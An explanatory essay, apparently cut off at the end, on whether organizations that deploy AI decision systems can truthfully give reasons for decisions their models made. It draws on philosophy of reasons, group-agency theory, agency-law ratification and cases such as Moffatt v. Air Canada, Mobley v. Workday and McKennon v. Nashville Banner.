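# Can an organization be held responsible for reasons it never had?

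## What it means for an organization to have a reason

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system to make or support its decisions, as distinct from the company that built the system. Banks use them to decide who may borrow, insurers to decide which claims to pay, and public agencies to sort applications. People often want to know why a decision went against them, and in some settings the law gives them a right to an answer. It is hard to say what would count as a true answer, because it isn't obvious that an organization has reasons in the way a person does.

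Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and the applicant complains. A manager who had no part in the refusal opens the file, sees four employers in three years, and tells the applicant that the reason was unstable income. But the model never used income stability. The applicant's score fell below the lender's cut-off because of other inputs, such as the number of recent credit applications and the age of the oldest account.

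The manager may still have made a decent case against the loan. Unstable income counts against lending to someone, so it is a justifying reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of a decision whether or not anyone acted on it. It was not an operative reason, meaning a consideration that moved the decision-maker, or drove the system's output, at the time. Philosophers usually call justifying reasons "normative" and operative reasons "motivating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, and a government may bring it in for that reason. If the government instead brings it in because several ministers have money invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks, reducing child obesity is still a reason for the tax, but it isn't the government's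 reason.

Othello kills Desdemona because he believes, wrongly, that she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fact can explain an action without justifying it or motivating the agent. Software produces many such facts. The age of the applicant's oldest account explains the refusal, but nobody at the lender ever took it to count against this applicant. "Operative reason" covers both the thought that moves a person and the input that drives a system, so the term doesn't settle whether the input is also the *lender's* reason.

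A justifying reason can be outweighed. Unstable income counts against the loan to some extent, but a large deposit might outweigh it. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can have a justifying reason without knowing about it. Suppose the job changes were not in the file and the lender learned of them a month after the refusal. Objectivists hold that what you have reason to do depends on the facts alone, so a host has conclusive reason not to serve a poisoned cake even if nobody knows about the poison. Perspectivists hold that it depends on what you know or believe, so the ignorant host may be justified in serving it. On the objectivist view the lender had a good reason to refuse from the start, and on the perspectivist view it acquired one a month later, but on neither view were the job changes an operative reason for the refusal.

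### Rationalizing, confabulating, lying

The manager gave a post-hoc rationalization by presenting a justifying reason as though it had been the operative one. The term describes a mismatch between what the manager said and how the decision was made, and it leaves open whether the manager was honest. The applicant hears "unstable income" either way. If the manager sincerely assumed that the model had used the same facts a human would notice, the answer was a confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons (here the lender's, for which the manager was speaking). In experiments, people have confabulated about choices they themselves had made a moment earlier. If the manager knew that the model had no input for income stability, the answer was a lie. If the lie was meant to hide the operative reason, perhaps that the score relied on the applicant's postcode, it was also a pretext.

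A small change of wording would have avoided this. "I don't know what drove the score, but with this job history we would have refused anyway" gives a justifying reason without identifying the operative one. The claim that the lender would have refused anyway is new, however, and needs separate evidence.

Sending the manager to an explanation tool instead of the file may not help much. Many such tools build a second model to explain the first model's outputs. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, warn that the results look like plausible explanations but often aren't guaranteed to be correct. Critics call this rationalization by machine, and their criticism leads Babic and colleagues (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, to ask for justifying reasons instead.

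### Liability, answerability and blame

How much the invented reason matters depends on what the applicant is after.

Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences of an act, and it often doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, although nobody at head office had any reason for the collision. Some liability does depend on reasons, most clearly in discrimination law, where a lender may reject an applicant because of their debts but not because of their race.

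To be answerable for an action is to be open to a fair demand to say why one did it and to defend it. Defending the refusal takes only a justifying reason, which the manager can find in the file at any time, but saying why the lender refused takes an operative reason, which a later search cannot create.

Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and that the wrong reflects a fault in them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, harm that one person does to another usually prompts blame. The reasons someone acted on affect how bad the fault is. Refusing out of spite, for example, is worse than refusing out of carelessness. But carelessness is also a fault, and a careless person may have had no reason for what went wrong.

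So only answerability strictly needs an operative reason. A lender can pay compensation without one, and can deserve blame for not having one, but it can't truthfully tell an applicant why it refused unless something at the lender was the reason. The applicant can still fairly demand an explanation from a lender that had no reason, and "we had no reason concerning you in particular" is an honest but damaging reply.

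### Where an organization's reasons could come from

On one natural account, an organization's reasons are those of the people who act for it. When a loan officer reads a file and refuses because the income is too low, we say that the bank refused because the income was too low, and the law has rules of attribution that settle whose knowledge and purposes count as the company's. Anthony Quinton put a philosophical version of this idea plainly in the 1970s, arguing that talk of a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. To say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, for example, is to say that all or most industrial workers are. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) quotes Quinton's passage and argues against it.

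If we apply that to the lender, we find no reason for its decision about this applicant. The people who chose the model's inputs and approved the cut-off no doubt had reasons, but those concerned default rates across thousands of loans, and none of these people thought about this applicant.

Peter French, in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), looked instead to the organization's procedures. In his account, a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who holds which authority and a set of rules and policies that mark some decisions as the corporation's own. A director may vote for a merger in the hope of a bonus, but if the vote passes through the right channels and fits established policy, the corporation still merges for the corporate reason, such as entering a new market. This account suits automated decisions rather well. If the lender's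 credit policy says to decline anyone below the cut-off, the refusal is the lender's act, and "the score was below our cut-off" is the lender's reason. But that reason explains little, because the policy doesn't cover how the score was produced. Critics have objected that the official chart is a poor guide to how companies actually decide, and that only the individuals inside them can intend anything. The first objection has some force here too, because a manager who improvises reasons from the file is not following any policy that the lender adopted.

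Pettit and Christian List offer a third account, in which a group can hold a view that no member holds. It starts from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the lender has no model, only a committee of three loan officers. The committee's rule is to grant a loan if and only if the applicant has sufficient income and a clean credit history.

| | Income sufficient? | History clean? | Grant the loan? |
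|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer applies the rule correctly. B refuses because of the credit history and C refuses because of the income, so the loan fails by two votes to one. In its letter to the applicant, the committee can't honestly say that it found the income insufficient, because it found the income sufficient by two votes to one. It can't cite the credit history either, for the same reason. No reason for refusing had majority support. The tally explains the outcome, but it isn't something that counts against the applicant. The problem is older than AI, since three people voting on paper could produce it.

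The pattern was first noticed in courts. Pettit credits the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who saw that a panel of three judges could find by one majority that there was a valid contract, by another that the defendant's conduct would breach it, and still rule by majority for the defendant. This can happen whenever each premise has the support of a different majority but only a minority accepts all of them, as only A does in the loan committee.

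A committee in this position can let the votes on the conclusion decide, which means refusing the loan and contradicting its own findings, or it can let the votes on the premises decide and grant the loan, with reasons, over the objection of two of its three members. Pettit describes a more extreme case, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Two of the three workers accept each consideration in favour (the danger is serious, the measure would work, the loss is bearable), but each worker doubts a different one and so votes against the sacrifice. If the group goes by its premises, it will approve a sacrifice that all its members reject.

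The committee can also keep the refusal and reverse one of its findings to match, for example by recording that the income was insufficient after all. As Pettit says, this is a perfectly logical way to restore consistency. But reversing the finding on history would work equally well, and logic doesn't determine which one to reverse. If the committee votes for the change only when the applicant asks for a reason, the new finding is a post-hoc rationalization.

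Better voting rules won't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for issues linked in this way, no procedure can accept any combination of individually consistent views, give every member equal weight, settle every proposition by the same rule applied to the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose will usually give up some responsiveness to their members, because the problem returns over time even when they avoid it on a single day. Suppose a party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to increase other spending, its earlier commitments may already settle the answer, whatever a majority now prefers. A party that ignored them would be ridiculed. Pettit calls holding a group to consistency in this way "collectivizing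 reason", and concludes, against Quinton, that a group that does this has judgments and intentions of its own.

That conclusion is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes critics who deny that groups can be moral agents from critics who think that holding groups responsible is unfair to their members. But one can accept much of the argument without deciding whether committees have minds. A group needs some way of reaching a joint judgment before it can report one. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on the theory of combining judgments, gives voting procedures and deliberation protocols as examples, and says that a random crowd of pedestrians lacks the required integration.

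On income stability, the lender with the model is in much the same position as the crowd. It has plenty of organizational structure, but it never used any of it to consider whether the applicant's income was stable. The lender could adopt the manager's reason today and hold itself to it, by refusing the next applicant who has had four employers in three years or explaining why it didn't. Unstable income would then be one of the lender's reasons, but it still would not be the reason for the earlier refusal.

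### Organizations that act first

Some organizational researchers doubt the assumption made so far, that organizations normally have reasons and sometimes lose track of them.

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argued that most organizational activity doesn't start as a response to a problem. A factory makes goods on a Tuesday morning because people came in, the machines were there and making goods is what the place does. But society expects actions to be responses to something, so organizations supply problems that their actions can be said to address. Drawing on earlier work about how people talk through shared troubles, Starbuck says they first agree on a cure, then settle on a core problem that the cure would solve, and then build a theory connecting the two, which they test against past events. Some of this is lying, as when police officers falsify reports. Some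 of it is involuntary and close to confabulation, because memory favours whatever makes a past action look sensible. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened.

Starbuck also noticed that routines which never change need justifications vague enough to reuse. Managers at Facit, a Swedish maker of mechanical calculators, classed the arrival of electronic ones as a "competitive threat", a category they had used for years, and kept making mechanical calculators until the company nearly went bankrupt. A scoring model is a very clear example of an unreflective routine, and "unstable income" is somewhat vague in the same way, since a manager can find something unstable in a great many files.

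Karl Weick, a psychologist of organizations, put the general idea as a question: how can I know what I think until I see what I say? In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) added an account of when people become firmly committed to reasons they form after acting. A casual explanation is enough for an action that is private and easy to undo, but people search harder for a justification when the action is public, irrevocable and freely chosen. They can hold that justification more strongly than an ordinary belief, and it can become an assumption that nobody examines. Weick's main case is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Management had kept the dangerous production process secret and justified this partly as a way to prevent unnecessary alarm. On the night of the leak, the staff turned off the warning siren after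 five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for ninety minutes.

Weick compiled his account from other people's histories of the disaster, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it. If the mechanism is real, an invented reason misleads the person who asked and can also become a real reason for the next decision. A manager who has told one applicant in writing that the lender rejects applicants for unstable income has some incentive to believe it and to act on it.

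The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that the mismatch between what organizations say and what they do is useful to them. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, describes a city government whose leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments before an election, put a new school at the top and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election the same politicians ranked the school next to last, a month later they left it out of the budget, and the following year the city built a town hall. Brunsson considered this a kind of success, because the city had met one set of demands with talk, another with decisions and a third with action. This can happen without any individual being a hypocrite, since different departments can produce the talk and the action independently. A lender's complaints office and its modelling team could easily do the same.

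Brunsson also holds that organizations mobilize people to act by considering few alternatives, dwelling on the advantages of the favoured one and fitting the goals to it afterwards. If that's right, the careful weighing of reasons that an applicant imagines might have prevented anyone from acting. Skelley's (2000) review of Brunsson's books, *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration*, describes leaders who don't control what their subordinates do but can gain legitimacy by claiming responsibility for it.

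Skelley finds Brunsson's evidence slim because it consists of case studies, mostly from Scandinavia, that may not justify such confident conclusions. Starbuck relies heavily on companies in crisis, which don't represent companies in general. Such work can show that organizations sometimes act first and find reasons later, but not how often. Even the factory's routine on Tuesday morning has a reason behind it because, as Starbuck says, the founders set up the factory to produce goods. That is a reason for having the routine, but not for each thing the routine does. Likewise, there is a reason for having the lender's model, but not for each thing the model does.

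Courts and regulators have to decide cases before this dispute is settled. In these cases, an organization has done something to someone, had a bad reason or none at the time, and now offers a better one. The court or regulator must decide whether the better reason can make the decision the organization's own and serve as an answer to the person who asks why, or whether it shows only that someone who had thought about the matter might have decided the same way.

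## Approving an act after the event: the law of ratification

Under agency law, an organization can ratify, or approve afterwards, an act that someone did on its behalf without authority. The law then treats the person as having had authority from the start. If approval after the event could give an organization reasons as well as acts, we ought to find evidence of this in the law of ratification.

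The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law. Courts often follow the Restatement, although no legislature enacted it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two persons, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Companies count as persons under this definition.

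### How ratification works

Suppose a hotel employs a buyer with authority to order linen. Without asking anyone, the buyer signs a contract in the hotel's name for an antique chandelier. If the dealer had no good reason to think the buyer was authorized to do this, the contract doesn't bind the hotel unless the hotel ratifies it.

The hotel can ratify the purchase only because the buyer was acting for it. Under section 4.03 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, as the principal's agent. If a stranger had bought the chandelier for a private flat, the hotel could not get it by ratifying the purchase.

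The hotel must also consent. It can say that it accepts the contract or show this by its conduct, for example by hanging the chandelier in the lobby. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a court may infer consent when a principal receives and keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act. Silence counts as consent only if something else, such as the parties' past dealings, gives it that meaning. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), adds that in American law a ratification can take effect even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the other party, so a note in the hotel's own files could be enough. If the hotel tells the dealer that it has ratified, and the dealer relies on this to its detriment, section 4.08 may stop the hotel from later denying the ratification.

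To ratify an act, a person must consent to that act in particular. DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer that had paid the lawyer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not accept that without further investigation, because nothing in the client's paperwork with the fund indicated that taking its money meant approving the settlement.

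A principal must also know the material facts, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty for deployers. The principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. The hotel can't keep the chandelier and reject the price, and if the buyer lied to the dealer to get the contract, the hotel takes on the legal consequences of the lies.

The ratification then takes effect from the day the buyer signed. DeMott compares this power to an option, since the hotel can watch the market for chandeliers and ratify only if prices go up. Section 4.05 limits this advantage by barring ratification once the dealer has said it is withdrawing, or circumstances have changed so much that holding the dealer to the contract would be unfair.

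### The lenders and the text messages

In December 2011 Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message offering a loan of up to $5,000. The message broke the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls and texts to mobile phones. AC Referral, a marketing firm at the end of a chain of contracts, had sent it. Three payday lenders bought the names of potential customers from a company called LeadPile, which got them from a marketing company called Click Media, which got them from thousands of small firms like AC Referral. Kristensen brought a class action against everyone in the chain except AC Referral. By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, his only remaining argument was that the defendants had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits while unreasonably failing to look into how AC Referral was sending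 them.

Judge Ikuta (2018), writing for a three-judge panel in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services*, followed the Restatement and rejected this. The lenders and LeadPile had no contract with AC Referral, and AC Referral's staff had not heard of them before the lawsuit. AC Referral was not their agent and had never claimed to be, so they could not ratify its texts, whatever they had gained from them.

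Click Media, by contrast, had a contract with AC Referral, which was its agent. The claim against Click Media failed because Kristensen had no evidence that it knew the texts were unlawful. Click Media knew that texts might go out because the contract allowed AC Referral to send them, but the contract also required AC Referral to obey the Act.

That would not have protected Click Media if it had knowingly taken the risk of being ignorant. In another of the Restatement's chandelier examples, a principal knows that its agent has acquired a chandelier from an old building, and ratifies the deal without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal is still bound by the deal. More generally, a principal takes the risk when it knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and ratifies without investigating. Ikuta held that Click Media knew no such facts,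 since marketing by text message was commonplace and not a warning sign. Click Media did contact AC Referral about allegedly unlawful texts in April 2012 and again in March 2013, but the five weeks covered by the class action had ended by then.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, is stricter about knowledge. It requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Its comment cites the previous Restatement (1958) and a 1963 case, but not *Kristensen*. It is hard to see how both standards could be right. The owner of the uninspected chandelier did not have full and complete knowledge, so a jury that took the instruction literally would have to find no ratification, while under the Restatement the owner pays for the rewiring.

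### An act without its reasons

Suppose the hotel's buyer chose the chandelier because the dealer was a cousin, and the hotel keeps it because guests like to photograph it. Once the hotel ratifies the purchase, it counts as having bought the chandelier on the day the buyer signed. But the chandelier's popularity with guests is the hotel's reason for ratifying, not the buyer's reason for signing. Ratifying is a separate, later decision, and the hotel may have based it on facts that nobody could have known on the day of the purchase.

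Ratification puts the hotel in the position it would have had if it had authorized the purchase beforehand, but prior authorization would not have given it the buyer's motives. A hotel that sends someone to find a chandelier doesn't start wanting to do business with that person's cousin. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, treats ratification as a form of attribution, in which the law counts an agent's agreement to a contract as the principal's own. Even on this view, the law attributes the agreement, which different people can make for very different reasons.

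The manager in the loan example could likewise read the file and stand by the refusal because of the job history, but that would be a new decision with its own reason.

The knowledge requirement is harder to apply to the lender. Click Media knew that AC Referral could send texts, but not the fact that made them unlawful. A lender's scoring model might rely on postcodes that stand in for race. If the lender knows only that the model refused an applicant, and can't find out which inputs mattered, it arguably lacks a material fact in the same way. Under the model instruction, the less the lender understood about its scoring model, the harder it would be to prove that it had ratified the results. Under the Restatement, a lender that knows it can't see how the model works and approves the refusal anyway has probably accepted the risk of not knowing. *Kristensen* suggests that using a common type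 of tool would not be a warning sign in itself, though a run of complaints from one neighbourhood might be. A lender that accepts the risk becomes liable for the refusal but is no better able to explain it.

The law of ratification may also not apply to software. The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons who both consent, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program can't be an agent. Ratification also cures a lack of authority, and a lender's model normally has authority because the lender installed it to make these decisions. Ratification fits better where an employee has used a tool without permission. If a loan officer secretly ran applications through a public chatbot, management could ratify what the officer did by letting the refusals stand after finding out.

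DeMott observes that in the United States, those who rely on ratification are almost always third parties. Typically, someone who has suffered harm argues that an organization approved the harmful act, and the organization denies having approved it. Organizations do not usually invoke the doctrine to claim a decision as their own.

### Liable without approving anything

An injured person usually doesn't need to show that the employer approved of the act. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, whether or not the employer knew about them. This rule, called vicarious liability, makes the employer of a careless delivery driver pay for the harm the driver causes. The employee's purposes can still matter. An employee who pursues an independent course of conduct, without meaning to serve any purpose of the employer,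 is outside the scope of employment.

That test makes little sense for software, which is not an employee and may have no purposes to examine. The tribunal in the best-known chatbot case didn't need the test.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed the difference in price, about $880, before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted in Sookman (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, said the airline was in effect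 suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said the chatbot was just a part of the website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. A US court has since treated ChatGPT similarly, as the government's instrument, in a case about cancelled humanities grants.

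Air Canada's staff disowned the chatbot's advice, which is the opposite of ratifying it, but the airline still had to pay $812.02. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That failure was the airline's own, and one can establish it without knowing why the chatbot answered as it did.

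The case is minor and doesn't bind American courts, but California has since passed a similar law. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 statute under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute doesn't make deployers liable for everything their systems do.

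### Mobley v. Workday

It is harder to decide who is liable when liability depends on someone's reasons and the organization using a system bought it from another company. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

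Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that the federal laws against discrimination apply to employers. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company becomes such an agent when employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

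The agent here is Workday, the company, so the ruling doesn't conflict with Kleinberger's view that a program can't be an agent. The ruling also doesn't relieve the employers of liability, since Lin repeated the established rule that an employer can't escape it by delegating.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who use it. The lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for *intentional* discrimination unless they knew. If the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be liable for discrimination that was plainly intentional. The agent theory closes that gap by making the vendor liable for acting on its own discriminatory reason, without attributing that reason to the employers.

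Agency law doesn't supply a reason where nobody had one. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and being aware of a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. She let his disparate impact claims proceed. These concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, and they don't require proof of a discriminatory motive.

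The case has since expanded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants over forty join, and in December she approved a plan for notifying them. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that Lin disagreed, holding that under California law a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

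Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists two other rulings from that summer. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. A month earlier the court had ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results of Workday's bias testing, so the company did not have to hand them over. A company may therefore know quite a lot about what its system does without having to tell the people it affects. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate.

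### Are AI systems agents in the legal sense?

In the software industry, an "agent" is a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and some lawyers have suggested taking the word in its legal sense too. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't cover which methods are off limits, what the agent must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has dealt with questions like these for centuries with human agents. But Kolt doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

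Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical of the comparison. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. They use the law to identify harms, then look for engineering that avoids them. For instance, they would stop an agent from exceeding its authority partly by limiting what it can do through its interfaces with other systems. They also want better explanations of what an agent has done or is about to do, so that users can correct or prevent its mistakes.

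Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt less than it seems, since Kolt also calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Their approach seems more useful for a deployer that has to answer for a decision, because limits on a system and an explanation of what it is about to do can be in place before anyone complains.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay make a third proposal in a white paper for CodeX, Stanford's legal informatics centre. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, the paper separates the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from that of how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Gervais and Nay would reserve personhood for humans and the entities the law already recognizes, and attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and organizations behind it. They call such systems "phantom agents" because the systems affect the world but can't bear responsibility themselves.

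Gervais and Nay also argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct, and they impute it to corporations, which have no minds. They therefore propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how far the system went beyond what a human directed, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the deployer used it. No court has adopted this test. If one did, it might help a claimant like Mobley, whose intentional claims failed for lack of facts about what Workday intended. But a deployer could not honestly tell a rejected applicant that this intent was its reason, because the court would have assigned it afterwards to decide who was liable.

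## A good reason found too late: McKennon v. Nashville Banner

In 1990 the Nashville Banner, a Tennessee newspaper, dismissed Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary who had worked there for decades. The company said it was cutting staff to save money. McKennon thought the reason was her age, and sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which forbids employers to dismiss older workers because of their age.

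Before any trial, the Banner's lawyers questioned McKennon under oath. She admitted that she had copied several confidential financial documents and taken them out of the building because she was worried about her job. She called them her "insurance" and "protection", according to the *Enforcement Guidance on after-acquired evidence and McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* (1995) from the EEOC, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints. The Banner dismissed her a second time by letter, adding that it would have dismissed her immediately if it had known about the documents.

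The Banner then asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. For the purposes of that request, it conceded that it had discriminated but argued that McKennon should still get nothing. Four of its executives had testified that they would have dismissed her as soon as they found out. The trial judge agreed with the Banner, and so did the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee.

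Other courts had disagreed about such cases. Fick (1994), in *If I Knew Then What I Know Now*, traces the Banner's position to a 1988 ruling by another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit. That court accepted that a fact the employer didn't know could not have caused the dismissal, but held that the employee had no legal injury because the employer could have dismissed the employee lawfully. Courts that rejected this position relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) that an employer can't win by offering a good reason "if that reason did not motivate it at the time of the decision".

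The transcript of the oral argument, *Christine McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Company* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1994), shows the justices pressing the Banner's lawyer, Eddie Wayland, on this point. One justice imagined being a thoroughly incompetent employee who draws a nice salary because the employer hasn't noticed, then loses the job because of age, and asked why that was not an injury. Wayland answered that the employee's own failings were another cause of the injury. The justice replied that they could not be the cause, since the employer didn't know about them. Wayland said they were still "a fact at the time".

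That is an objectivist's answer, on which the Banner had a good reason to dismiss McKennon from the day she copied the documents. But the Act forbids dismissing someone *because of* age, so liability depends on the operative reason. Irving Gornstein, arguing for the federal government on McKennon's side, said that evidence found later couldn't change the fact that the Banner had already broken the law.

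The Court ruled unanimously for McKennon in January 1995. It reasoned that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have" (quoted in Call The Right Attorney's *After Acquired Evidence*, 2025), so it could not later claim to have dismissed her for the lawful reason.

### What the late reason was still good for

The documents did affect what McKennon could recover. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), an employee in this position ordinarily can't get the job back or receive front pay, which is money for future wages. It would be pointless to make an employer take back someone it could lawfully dismiss immediately. Back pay, for wages already lost, should normally run from the dismissal until the day the employer discovered the misconduct. From then on the employer knows of a lawful reason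 for dismissal, and a court can't require it to ignore that reason, even if it learned of it only through the lawsuit.

At oral argument, one justice had described a hypothetical employee who is fired because of age. Ten months later the employer discovers that the employee was a thief, and the court gives judgment fourteen months after that. McKennon's lawyer and the government wanted back pay for all 24 months, unless the employer could show that it would have caught the thief anyway, while Wayland wanted no back pay. Under the rule the Court adopted, the employee would normally get ten months' pay, though the employer could sue for the stolen money.

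To get this limit, an employer must prove that the misconduct was so serious that it would in fact have dismissed the employee for that alone. The EEOC told its investigators to check how the employer had treated other people, and gave the example of an insurance company that dismisses a 55-year-old claims adjuster because it wants a younger image. The company later learns that the adjuster had submitted $2,600 in false expense claims. It had recently dismissed two other adjusters for padding their expenses by $500 and $1,200, so the back pay stops on the day it discovered the false claims. If the adjuster had only forgotten to return $50 to petty cash, and had paid it back a week later when reminded, the back pay would probably continue.

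The EEOC also held that a late discovery doesn't reduce punitive damages, where a statute allows them, because they depend on the employer's motive at the time. The same goes for compensation for emotional harm that the discrimination caused.

### When the other reason was already there

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the employer had two reasons for its decision from the start. Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure, had quarrelled with a colleague, cafeteria staff and students. He also telephoned a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. About a month later, the school board decided not to renew his contract. When he asked why, the superintendent wrote back, citing the phone call and obscene gestures he had made in the cafeteria.

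The First Amendment protected the phone call but not the gestures. The lower courts ordered the board to reinstate Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in its decision. The Supreme Court thought this was too generous, since a teacher with a poor record could make himself harder to remove by saying something controversial. It required Doyle to show that the call was a motivating factor. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. The board eventually won, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1982.

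In both cases, courts consider whether the employer would have done the same thing anyway. If so, Doyle's claim fails, but McKennon's award is only reduced. One justice asked Wayland why it should matter whether the employer discovered the misconduct before or after the dismissal. A good answer is that the two cases involve different hypothetical situations. If we remove the phone call from the board's decision and change nothing else, the board still knows about the gestures and may still let Doyle go. If we remove age from the Banner's decision in the same way, the Banner still doesn't know about the documents, so McKennon keeps her job unless we also add knowledge that the Banner didn't have.

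The same-decision defence isn't always complete. In 1991 Congress amended the main federal statute on race and sex discrimination at work. Under the amendment, if an unlawful motive played a part in a decision, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law, but the remedies against it are limited.

### Changing the explanation

An employer that finds a better reason late may be tempted to present it as the original one, but doing so can turn a weak case against the employer into a strong one. Syfert's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Prods., Inc* reproduces the Supreme Court's leading opinion on false explanations, from 2000. Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old production-line supervisor, had worked for a toilet-seat maker for forty years. The company dismissed him and hired three people in their thirties to fill the job.

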